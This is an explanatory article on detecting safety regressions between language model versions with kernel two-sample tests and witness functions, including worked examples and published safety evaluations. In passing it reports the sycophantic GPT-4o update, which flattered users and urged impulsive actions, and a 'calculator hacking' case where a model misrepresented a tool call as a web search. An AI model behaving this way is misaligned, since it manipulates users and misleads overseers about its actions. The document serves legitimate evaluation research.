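# Using kernel witness functions to find where a new model version behaves less safely than the old one

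## What is a safety regression, and why can an average hide it?

A safety regression occurs when a new version of a language model behaves less safely than the old one on some kind of prompt. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, change them many times a year. Before a release, they run safety tests and compare the results with those of the version already in use. The average score can hold steady or rise even if the new version is much less safe on a few prompts, because small improvements on most prompts can offset those losses.

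A kernel two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, and its witness function is largest in magnitude where the two sets differ most. Using the test to compare two versions of a model might show which kinds of prompt the new version handles worse. Researchers have studied the parts of this idea separately, but using it as a release test for safety is still a proposal. The problem it is meant to solve is better documented.

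### Comparing two versions

An update may be a new model with a new name or a further round of training for an existing one. Some changes may be unannounced. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of coding prompts, reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test on a database function one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. An unannounced infrastructure change could explain the difference, but so could ordinary randomness in the model's output.

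Developers can also make a model less safe by accident. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result that fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can erode a model's safety training even when every example is harmless. Newer models are also not reliably safer overall. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Compared with the older models, the violation rate fell in five of the newer ones and rose in four.

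Evaluators usually test both versions on the same items, so that differences between the questions aren't mistaken for differences between the models. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of prompts whenever the model changes, to check for weakened refusals, among other things.

Then the responses need grades. At this scale, another model, a judge or classifier, usually gives each response an unsafe score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. In published figures, higher is often better. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model's release, uses "not_unsafe", the share of responses that do not break the company's content policies.

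Counting refusals is a convenient shortcut for measuring safety when every prompt is harmful and should be refused, but it is misleading for other prompt sets. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a comparison of four models on Chinese safety questions, found that refusal rates alone did not explain which models gave fewer unsafe answers. It also used a third label, "disputed", for responses that could not be settled as safe or unsafe, and left them out of its safe and unsafe rates.

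### A regression inside an improvement

Take an invented case with 10,000 harmful prompts, of which 200 share one theme. A refusal scores 0 and any other response scores 1.

| Prompts | Number | Old version refuses | New version refuses | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared theme | 200 | 190 (95%) | 110 (55%) | −40 points |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,408 (96%) | 9,555 (97.5%) | +1.5 points |
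| Total | 10,000 | 9,598 (95.98%) | 9,665 (96.65%) | +0.67 points |

The new version refuses 147 more of the ordinary prompts and 80 fewer of the themed ones, so total refusals rise by 67. The average unsafe score changes by −0.0067 (new minus old), an improvement, while the average on the theme changes by +0.40. Because the theme makes up 2% of the set, a 40-point fall in its refusal rate lowers the overall rate by only 0.8 points, and a 1.5-point gain on the other prompts more than offsets that.

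Whether this is a good trade depends on the theme. If those 200 prompts ask for help with a serious crime, few people would accept it, but a reader who sees only the bottom row can't tell that the trade was made.

One response to the problem is to look at each prompt separately. A negative flip is a prompt that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the benchmark's answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". They compared six pairs of old and new models. Average accuracy rose in all six, by between 4 and 29 percentage points, but every update also made some correct answers wrong. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old models in the five closely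 matched pairs solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analyzed, and each new model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. These flips are errors of correctness, but a refusal that is lost in an update has the same form.

The table gives only a range for the number of negative flips. The old version failed to refuse ten of the theme's prompts, so the theme has between 80 and 90 negative flips, depending on how many of those ten the new version refuses. The other 9,800 prompts have between 0 and 245. Researchers also calculate the negative flip rate differently. Yan, Xiong, Kundu and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, an early paper on image classifiers, divide negative flips by the total number of items, whereas Sheng and Lu divide by the number of items the old model got right. With 80 flips in all, the first method gives 0.80% and the second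 gives 0.83%. Both rates are averages over the whole set and hide the theme about as well as the refusal rate does. On the theme alone, the negative flip rate would be at least 40%.

### What a statistical test can say about the example

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Two runs of an unchanged model will rarely produce the same number of refusals. A two-sample test allows for this variation by checking whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

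The test starts from the null hypothesis that there is no difference. It produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The analyst picks a threshold beforehand, often 0.05, and reports a difference when the p-value falls below it. This threshold sets the false-positive rate, which is how often the test reports a difference when none exists. The test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that does exist, and it grows with the size of the difference and the amount of data.

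When the two sets of responses are treated as separate samples, this test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the totals in the table. The new version does refuse more harmful prompts than the old one, so the statistics are sound, but they strengthen the misleading impression. The same test on the 200 themed prompts gives a p-value far below one in a billion, but the analyst must already know about the theme to run it.

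A small sample can also hide a regression. If the whole set had held 500 prompts, about ten would have belonged to the theme. A fall from nine refusals to five among those ten gives a p-value of about 0.14 on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, so a 40-point drop would pass as noise. Testing many candidate themes, on the other hand, can produce false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, a hundred tests of an unchanged model will produce about five.

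Noise is worst for single prompts, but repeated sampling helps. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times and called a change reliable only when it exceeded the variation between runs. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two releases of Meta's open model, but 270 questions reliably got worse while 321 reliably improved. Both counts were higher than randomly reshuffling the version labels would normally produce. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the number of questions that got worse was within the range of chance, so the evidence for change in both directions is stronger for Llama.

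Cacioli also found that a single deterministic answer per question was an unreliable way to detect changes in the Llama update. It missed 42% of the questions on which the model had reliably changed, and a quarter of those it marked as changed showed no reliable change, so a list of negative flips from one run is a rough guide at best.

### Averages over real safety tests

Developers' own safety reports show the same pattern. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult conversations in eight categories of disallowed content. The average "not_unsafe" score, with each category weighted equally, fell only from 93.1% to 93.0%, while the score for gore fell from 80.0% to 70.8%. OpenAI publishes the category scores separately and named gore as the exception in its text.

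The August supplement to that report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives scores for the May and June updates of another model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Both updates had an equal-weight average of 94.2%. The self-harm score rose from 87.5% to 93.7%, while the score for sexual content involving minors, the most serious of the eight categories, fell from 99.1% to 93.9%. Taken at face value, that drop means the rate of unsafe responses in the category rose from about 1% to about 6%. The supplement gives no significance test for these two versions, so some of the changes may be noise.

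An average can also hide a regression on prompts from ordinary use. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol and found about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5, but prohibited sexual content rose 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. The company used Fisher's exact test with a threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories, so it should expect up to one false alarm in ten categories with no real change.

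More recent reports use the same layout. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate" by category and finds that the new model does as well as its predecessor or better across its safety evaluations. One score, for hateful content in prompts with images, fell, but the card describes the drop as not statistically significant. This means only that chance could account for the drop, and a real regression could also fail to reach significance on a test with little power.

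### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because of a behaviour that no release test was scoring. The new version, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April, was markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

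Before the release, offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test sets, looked good, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, where a small share of users gets the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the positive results and launched the model.

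OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI statement, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

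This miss differed from the one in the 10,000-prompt example because the reviewers had no score for the behaviour that had gone wrong. A finer breakdown of refusals would not have exposed it. Any method that compares scores is limited in the same way to the behaviours that those scores measure.

### Did it change, did it get worse, and where?

The GPT-4o reviewers confused whether the model's behaviour had changed with whether it had got worse. Testers had noticed a change, but the user ratings were misleading about whether it was for the worse. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed AI systems, makes the same distinction when it proposes a statistic for drift between versions: a value above zero is not in itself a failure. A new version may phrase every refusal differently and be exactly as safe as before, but a test that reacts to any difference will still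 flag it.

We also need to know which prompts a new model handles less safely, since a result on one set of prompts may not hold for another. In August 2026, OpenAI found a statistically significant regression on self-harm between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 96.7% to 90.1%, in simulated conversations with adversarial users. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. The company said it would keep monitoring and look into the disparity.

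Scores by category can partly show where a model has regressed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, grouping tests by type of risk revealed regressions that the overall rate of correct answers did not show. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a change, concentrated in particular dimensions of behaviour, that a single overall score would have missed. But someone has to choose the categories first. Suppose the 200 themed prompts in the example share a style, such as phrasing the request as a bedtime story, and are spread evenly across ten equal categories of harm. Every category then shows the same rise as the total, from 95.98% to 96.65%. The breakdown doesn't reveal the regression, and only someone who already suspected bedtime stories would think to add a category for them.

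OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that measuring a new kind of bad behaviour requires building a new evaluation, and that this requires knowing which harm to measure. OpenAI partly addresses the problem by replaying past conversations, so that nobody has to imagine the prompts. In a retrospective study, an automated search through replayed conversations found "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. However, the method depends on the traffic containing prompts that elicit the behaviour, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

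Another way to avoid relying on a list of categories is to give every prompt a position using an embedding. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts are close together. If the bedtime-story prompts are close together, they form a region where the unsafe score has jumped, and a search over positions could find that region before anyone has named it. If the embedding reflects only the harm requested and not how it is requested, the 200 bedtime-story prompts will be scattered among the other 9,800, and the search will miss the regression just as the categories did.

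## How does a kernel two-sample test work, and what is its witness function?

To search an embedding for regions where behaviour has changed, an analyst needs a rule for how close two prompts must be to count as neighbours. A kernel provides one. It is a function k(x, y) that takes two items and returns a score for their similarity. The most common choice, the Gaussian kernel, depends only on the distance between them:

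k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

An item's similarity to itself is 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between two items grows. The bandwidth, σ, sets how fast it falls. Two items have a similarity of 0.61 when they are one bandwidth apart, 0.14 at two bandwidths, and 0.01 at three.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard way to use such scores to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The items can be anything that has a kernel, including vectors and graphs. The steps are easiest to follow with plain numbers, but embeddings with hundreds of dimensions bring additional difficulties.

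### From similarities to a distance between distributions

Pick a location t and average its similarity to every item in a distribution. Repeating this for every t gives a function, the mean embedding of the distribution. (It represents a whole distribution, whereas the embedding of a text represents one text.) With a Gaussian kernel it looks like a smoothed histogram, high where items are dense and low where they are sparse. Write μP for the mean embedding of the old version's data and μQ for that of the new version's. The witness function is the difference between them:

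w(t) = μQ(t) − μP(t)

The witness function is positive where the new data are denser and negative where the old data are denser. Its estimated value at a point t is the average similarity of t to the new items minus its average similarity to the old ones.

The witness function also solves an optimisation problem that gives the test its statistic. Suppose an analyst chooses a function f and compares its average over the new data with its average over the old. If f can be any function, the comparison is useless, because f could equal +1 at every new value and −1 at every old one, and the averages would differ by 2 even if both samples came from the same distribution. Gretton and colleagues therefore wanted a set of functions rich enough to reveal any real difference but restricted enough for estimates to converge quickly as data accumulate.

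They chose the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, such as f = a₁k(x₁, ·) + a₂k(x₂, ·), and the limits of such sums. Each function has a length, ‖f‖, whose square is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j, and the unit ball contains the functions of length 1 or less. With a Gaussian kernel, every function in the ball stays between −1 and 1 and is smooth in the sense that its value changes by at most about 0.1 between two points a tenth of a bandwidth apart.

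The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the largest difference in averages that any function in the ball achieves. Finding that function takes three steps:

1. In this space, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(x, ·). Averaging over a distribution therefore makes the average of f over the old data equal to ⟨f, μP⟩, and its average over the new data equal to ⟨f, μQ⟩.
2. The difference between the averages is ⟨f, μQ − μP⟩, which is ⟨f, w⟩.
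3. Among functions of length 1, this inner product is largest when f points in the same direction as w. The best function is therefore w/‖w‖, and the difference it achieves is ‖w‖.

So the MMD is the length of the witness function. Squaring it and multiplying out gives a formula that needs only average similarities:

MMD² = (average for two new items) + (average for two old items) − 2 × (average for one new and one old item)

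Strictly, the function that attains the maximum is w/‖w‖. The unscaled w peaks in the same places and is easier to work with, because the squared MMD is the difference between w's averages over the two distributions (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022, *A Witness Two-Sample Test*).

### A case with four numbers

Let the old values be 0 and 1, the new values 1 and 2, and the bandwidth 1. The value 1 appears in both samples and cancels out, which leaves

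w(t) = ½k(2, t) − ½k(0, t)

At t = 0 the witness is ½(0.135 − 1), or about −0.432. At t = 1 the two terms are equal, so the witness is zero. At t = 2 it is about +0.432. It peaks at about 0.446 near t = 2.2, which is slightly farther from the old data than t = 2, so a witness point need not match any output from either version.

The average similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803 within the new sample, and the same within the old sample. The average similarity between the samples is 0.587, so the squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.432. The witness gives the same result, since it averages +0.216 over the new values and −0.216 over the old, a difference of 0.432. The height of the witness at 2 is also 0.432, but this is a coincidence of the example.

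This estimate is biased upwards because it includes each item's perfect similarity to itself. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased version that leaves out these self-comparisons, and here it is 0.039. The gap shrinks quickly with more data. With 20 values on each side, ten copies of each original value, the biased estimate is 0.432 and the unbiased one is 0.412.

Self-similarity also inflates the witness at the data points. Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, a paper on finding anomalies in particle physics data, removes each observation from the sample before computing the witness at its position. In the four-number example, this lowers the witness at 2 from 0.432 to 0.236. Without the correction, an isolated response from the new version can look slightly more typical of that version merely because it is in the sample.

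### The permutation test

A squared MMD of 0.432 means little until the analyst knows what chance would produce. The usual way to find out, according to Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, is now a permutation test:

1. Fix the kernel and the false-positive rate.
2. Compute the squared MMD between the old and new samples.
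3. Pool all the items, shuffle the labels "old" and "new" at random while keeping the group sizes, and compute the squared MMD again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 999, and count how many shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one. Call this count b.
5. The p-value is (b + 1)/(999 + 1).

If the two distributions are the same, the labels are arbitrary, and the real value is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 values. It therefore lands in the top 50 at most 5% of the time. Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026) stress in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* that this control of the false-positive rate holds at any sample size, whereas older methods relied on large-sample approximations. The guarantee assumes independent samples, so the shuffle needs to be reconsidered when both versions answer the same prompts.

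The test takes a manageable amount of computation. Ten thousand items from each version make about 200 million pairs, but the program computes each pair's similarity only once, and each shuffle just regroups those similarities.

The p-value includes an added 1 because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings, so it belongs in the count. Leaving it out can cause serious errors. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, imagine a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and calculates each p-value as b/1,000. Even if no gene differed between the groups, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. An analyst who tested thousands of regions of prompts this way would have the same problem. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs and the conditions under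 which they hold.

The four numbers can be labeled in six ways. Four of these, including the original, give a squared MMD of 0.432, and the other two give 0.355, so the p-value is 4/6, or 0.67. With only two values in each group, no result could be significant. Swapping the groups leaves the squared MMD unchanged, so at least two of the six labelings always match the observed value, and the p-value can't fall below one third.

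With the 20 values per side described above, the witness function and the biased estimate are unchanged, but fewer than three labellings in a million reach 0.432. A high witness peak is therefore evidence of a difference only if the sample is large enough.

### Bandwidth

The bandwidth decides which differences count. The table shows what happens to the four-number case when it changes.

| Bandwidth | Witness at 1.5 | Witness at 2 | Witness at 3 | Squared MMD |
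|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.432 | 0.298 | 0.432 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, the witness consists of two spikes, at 0 and 2, and a response at 1.5 affects neither. With continuous data, where no two values are equal, a small enough bandwidth makes every item similar only to itself. All labellings then give almost the same squared MMD, so the test has almost no power.

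At a bandwidth of 10, the witness is close to a straight line, and the squared MMD is close to the squared difference between the means divided by σ². If the numbers were unsafe scores, a test with a kernel this wide would do little more than compare two averages, and the regression on the themed prompts did not show up in the averages.

*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that squared MMD values from different kernels are not comparable, since doubling a kernel doubles the squared MMD. The drop from 0.500 to 0.010 down the table therefore does not mean that the evidence gets weaker. The paper instead compares kernels by the power of the resulting permutation tests.

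Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. They presented this as a compromise between the two extremes and left open how best to choose the bandwidth. The six distances among 0, 1, 1 and 2 have a median of 1, so the rule gives the bandwidth used here. More than a decade later, *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) still describes the median rule as standard in experiments because it works well, although most of the theory does not cover it.

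*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) used simulations to compare the median rule with five fixed bandwidths from 0.1 to 10, for an MMD test that compares outcomes after allowing for other variables. The false-positive rate stayed near 5% at every setting, but power was noticeably lower at 0.1 and at 10. The median rule performed about as well as the best fixed bandwidth, and sometimes better. A bad bandwidth therefore mostly makes the test miss real differences, which is a more worrying error in a safety test than a false alarm.

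The test is not valid if the analyst tries several bandwidths on the test data and keeps the one with the smallest p-value. Kübler and colleagues note that the ordinary test requires a kernel fixed in advance, and that researchers who want to optimise the kernel usually set aside part of the data to do so. Their own test uses that part to learn the witness function. The median rule is safer because the median distance in the pooled sample does not depend on the labels.

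### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

Some kernels cannot detect certain differences no matter how much data there is. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a degree-two polynomial kernel, which cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic.

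They illustrate the witness function with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper centre and heavier tails. Both have the same mean and variance, so comparing averages would not reveal a difference. They estimated the witness function from 20,000 samples with a Gaussian kernel. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution is denser, and positive in between.

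However, the guarantee applies to whole distributions, and real tests use samples. Wei and colleagues explain that an MMD test will detect any difference that makes the MMD greater than zero, given a large enough sample, but that a badly matched kernel may need an enormous one. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is reasonably good at finding pixel-level shifts in small, aligned images of handwritten digits, but it would need huge numbers of photographs to detect a change in what they depict.

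No choice of kernel removes the problem. Gretton and colleagues show this with an example that defeats every two-sample test. The first distribution is continuous, and the second picks at random, with replacement, from 10,000 items drawn from the first. The two are very different, because the second can produce at most 10,000 distinct values. But 100 draws from the second contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and they are then indistinguishable from 100 draws from the first. Without some assumption about the kind of difference to expect, no test can guarantee a given power at a given sample size.

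For text, the guarantee applies only to the distributions of embeddings. If the embedding leaves out a distinction, such as the bedtime-story style, even a characteristic kernel cannot recover it.

### The test detects change, not harm

The MMD is a distance, so it stays the same if the old and new versions are swapped. Suppose that higher values are worse. If the old version's values are 0 and 1 and the new version's are 1 and 2, the change is a regression, and the reverse is an improvement. Both give a squared MMD of 0.432 and a p-value of 0.67. Only the witness function distinguishes them, because its sign flips.

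The sign of the witness function shows whether a change is for the worse only if the data are ordered from good to bad. If the data are embeddings of responses, a positive value means that the new version gives that kind of response more often, whether it is a politer refusal or instructions for a crime. Judging harm then requires an unsafe score or someone to read the responses.

A large p-value does not show that the versions are the same, either. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) covers the separate problem of showing that two distributions are close enough to treat as equivalent.

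### Two outliers in the speed of light

Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, used the witness function to find where a statistical model misrepresents its data. One example uses 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light. Most cluster together, but two are far below the rest.

They fitted a normal distribution to all 66 values, drew 1,000 samples from it and compared them with the data using a Gaussian kernel. The p-value was below 0.001. The witness function, here the model minus the data, had a trough at the centre and a peak on each side, which showed that the model put too little probability in the middle and too much around it. This happened because the two outliers had widened the fitted curve.

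Lloyd and Ghahramani then refitted the normal distribution without the two outliers and tested the new fit against the full data. The p-value rose to about 0.5, even though the outliers were almost impossible under the new fit.

This is because no function in the unit ball exceeds 1 in absolute value, so two observations out of 66 can shift an average only slightly, however far away they are. Dorigo gives a general formula for the case where a share ε of the data comes from a different source. The squared MMD is then ε² times the squared MMD between that source and the rest. For a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD between any two distributions is at most 2, so the outliers can contribute no more than 2 × (2/66)², or about 0.002. With samples of 66 and 1,000, chance alone typically produces a squared MMD of around 0.01.

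Making a change more severe may barely raise the squared MMD, because similarity cannot fall below zero. If the new value 2 in the four-number example became 200, the mean of the new values would rise from 1.5 to 100.5, but the squared MMD would rise only from 0.432 to 0.500.

Lloyd and Ghahramani do not regard this as a failure. A smooth kernel detects "dense" discrepancies, which involve many observations, and a test sensitive to every kind of difference would have little power to detect any of them. This tradeoff is reasonable when the aim is to improve a model's overall fit, but it is harder to accept in a safety test, where two terrible responses may matter more than a slight shift in all the others.

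Comparing two versions of a language model is also more like the refit than the original fit, because there is no fitted curve for a few extreme responses to distort. In the original fit, the outliers caused a rejection only because they had distorted the curve. The witness function is less affected than the squared MMD when unusual responses are rare, since by Dorigo's formula it shrinks in proportion to ε rather than ε². If the share of unusual responses halves, their effect on the witness function also halves, while the squared MMD falls to a quarter.

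## What should be compared when both versions answer the same prompts?

When both versions answer the same prompts, any change is in the responses, so the comparison has to include the responses and keep each one matched to its prompt. Comparing the prompts alone would show no difference. If an analyst embeds the 10,000 prompts once for each version and computes the witness function between the two sets, the two averages are identical, so w(t) is zero everywhere and the squared MMD is also zero.

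For each prompt xᵢ, the old version's response is yᵢ and the new version's is yᵢ′. Published work offers at least four ways to compare the two versions, and these differ in what they can locate.

### Responses alone

The simplest design is to ignore the prompts and run the ordinary two-sample test on embeddings of the responses. Its witness function peaks at the kinds of response that the new version gives more often. This suits a change that appears across many kinds of prompts, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. An analyst could read the responses near a peak and look up the prompts that produced them.

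Comparing only the outputs can miss a change in which prompts get which kind of response. Suppose the old version refuses 100 prompts about weapons and answers 100 about medicine, and the new version does the reverse. Both versions give 100 refusals and 100 answers, so if the embedding mostly reflects whether a response is a refusal, the two samples look the same. An embedding that also reflects the subject would reveal the new weapons answers, but short or generic responses may contain little information about the subject. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026), which presents a method for finding prompts on which two generative models disagree, makes the same objection that comparing only outputs blurs prompt-dependent differences into one aggregate.

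### Prompts and responses together

A product kernel keeps each response attached to its prompt. It multiplies a kernel on prompts, k, by a kernel on responses, l, so two pairs count as similar only if their prompts are similar and their responses are too. The witness function then takes a prompt and a response:

w(x, y) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) [l(y, yᵢ′) − l(y, yᵢ)]

The witness function is positive where the new version gives responses like y to prompts like x more often than the old version did. In the weapons example, it would be positive for answers to weapons prompts and negative for refusals. According to *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026), if both kernels are Gaussian, their product is also characteristic.

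Lloyd and Ghahramani used this construction to criticise regression models, which predict an output from an input. They paired each input with the real output and then with an output drawn from the fitted model, and computed the MMD between the two sets of pairs. On a series of solar measurements, the witness function had a narrow trough during a period when the real values varied less than the model predicted. The inputs were identical in both sets, as they would be for two versions of a language model answering the same prompts.

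*Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (Glaser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) later applied this design to ProteinMPNN, a model that generates amino-acid sequences for a given protein structure. One experiment compared the model with a copy that differed only in temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The estimated squared MMD rose with the gap in temperature, and the test detected gaps of a size that matters to the model's users. This is close to a comparison of two model versions, although the experiment tested whether the outputs differed, not whether they had become worse.

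PromptSplit applies a product kernel to language models but does not use the witness function. It finds the directions in the joint space of prompts and responses along which one model's data vary more than the other's, and each direction picks out a group of prompts. Lotfian and colleagues first checked it on two sets of digit images that they had made differ on ten of 20 prompts, and it recovered those ten. They then ran it on the answers of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 to 20,000 trivia questions. Two of the strongest groups were questions about actors and questions about US presidents, categories that nobody had supplied.

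The disagreements the method finds are not necessarily regressions, because it treats cases where both models are wrong the same as cases where only one is. When asked who played Kelly in *Saved by the Bell*, Qwen 3 answered Morgan Freeman and Gemma 3 answered Teri Hatcher, and both were wrong. When asked for the second US president, Qwen 3 answered George Washington, while Gemma 3 correctly answered John Adams.

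A product kernel also needs matched prompts. If an analyst compared live conversations from before and after a launch, a change in what users asked would produce a positive MMD even if the model had not changed. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) gives this as the reason ordinary tests of joint distributions do not suit such data.

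### One prompt at a time

An analyst can also refuse to compare responses across prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether a company selling access to a language model was really serving the model it advertised. Their kernel equals l(y, y′) when two responses answer the same prompt and zero otherwise. The resulting squared MMD is, up to a constant factor, the average over prompts of the squared MMD between the two models' responses to each one. (With m equally likely prompts the constant is 1/m, which does not affect the p-value.)

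With this kernel, an analyst cannot mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between models, and can rank the prompts by their individual contributions to the statistic. But the kernel needs several responses to each prompt. With one response from each version, the only comparison left is between yᵢ and yᵢ′. Their similarity is the same in either order, so shuffling the labels within a prompt cannot change the statistic. Gao and colleagues drew ten or more responses per prompt on average, for sets of 25 prompts.

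It also doesn't pool evidence across similar prompts. Two hundred bedtime-story prompts become 200 separate comparisons, each with its own noise, and the statistic would be the same if the prompts were unrelated. A product kernel approaches this one as its bandwidth on prompts shrinks towards zero.

### The conditional witness function

The joint witness depends both on how much behaviour changed on prompts like x and on how many such prompts the test set contains. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effect with Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings and U-Statistic Regression* (Park, Shalit and colleagues, 2021) separates these two factors to study how a treatment, such as a drug or a training programme, changes the whole distribution of outcomes for a particular kind of person, not just the average outcome. Its conditional witness function fixes the person's characteristics x and is positive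 at outcomes that are more common with the treatment than without it.

One application was to a US job-training programme, among young, unmarried Black participants who had been out of work in both 1974 and 1975. Training shifted later earnings markedly upwards for those with a high school diploma and much less for those without.

For model versions, x is a prompt, the outcome is a response and the "treatment" is the update. The estimator works as follows:

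1. Compute the n × n matrix K of similarities between the tested prompts.
2. For a prompt of interest x, list its similarities to the tested prompts as a vector k(x).
3. Compute the weights β(x) = (K + nλI)⁻¹ k(x), where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that controls how much the estimate smooths.
4. For any response y, add up βᵢ(x) [l(y, yᵢ′) − l(y, yᵢ)] over all the prompts.

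Park and colleagues compute separate weights for treated and untreated people, because each person is in only one group. Two versions of a model can answer the same prompts, which avoids much of the difficulty in their problem. One set of weights is then enough, provided the analyst uses the same kernel and λ for both versions.

The last step has the same form as the joint witness, with βᵢ(x) in place of k(x, xᵢ)/n. The matrix inverse partly corrects for crowding, because a prompt with many near-duplicates shares its weight with them. However, the computation grows with the cube of the number of prompts, and the method depends on smoothness. Park and colleagues warn that estimates deteriorate badly when x has many dimensions, and an embedding of a prompt usually has hundreds.

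### A witness for worsening

All four designs test for any kind of change. A safety regression test needs to test specifically for change toward less safe behavior, and the unsafe score defines that direction. The method below is derived from the published formulas for product kernels, but those papers did not test it on safety scores.

Replace each response with its unsafe score, uᵢ for the old version and uᵢ′ for the new one, and let dᵢ = uᵢ′ − uᵢ. A positive dᵢ means that the new version did worse on prompt i. For the kernel on responses, take the product of the two scores. (Gao and colleagues note a similar choice: a kernel built on whether each response passes an automatic check makes the test respond to differences in accuracy.) The joint witness at a prompt x and score u becomes

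w(x, u) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) (u·uᵢ′ − u·uᵢ) = u · (1/n) Σ dᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The score u comes out as a common factor, and what remains depends on the prompt alone:

g(x) = (1/n) Σ dᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

This is a witness function over prompts that does not vanish. It adds up the changes in behaviour near x, giving closer prompts more weight, and is positive where behaviour got worse.

The statistic simplifies in the same way. Glaser and colleagues write the squared MMD as an average, over pairs of inputs, of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) multiplied by

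l(yᵢ′, yⱼ′) + l(yᵢ, yⱼ) − l(yᵢ′, yⱼ) − l(yᵢ, yⱼ′)

With products of scores, that expression factors into (uᵢ′ − uᵢ)(uⱼ′ − uⱼ), so

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢ dⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum is large when neighbouring prompts change in the same direction. An unbiased version leaves out the terms where i = j and divides by n(n − 1) instead of n².

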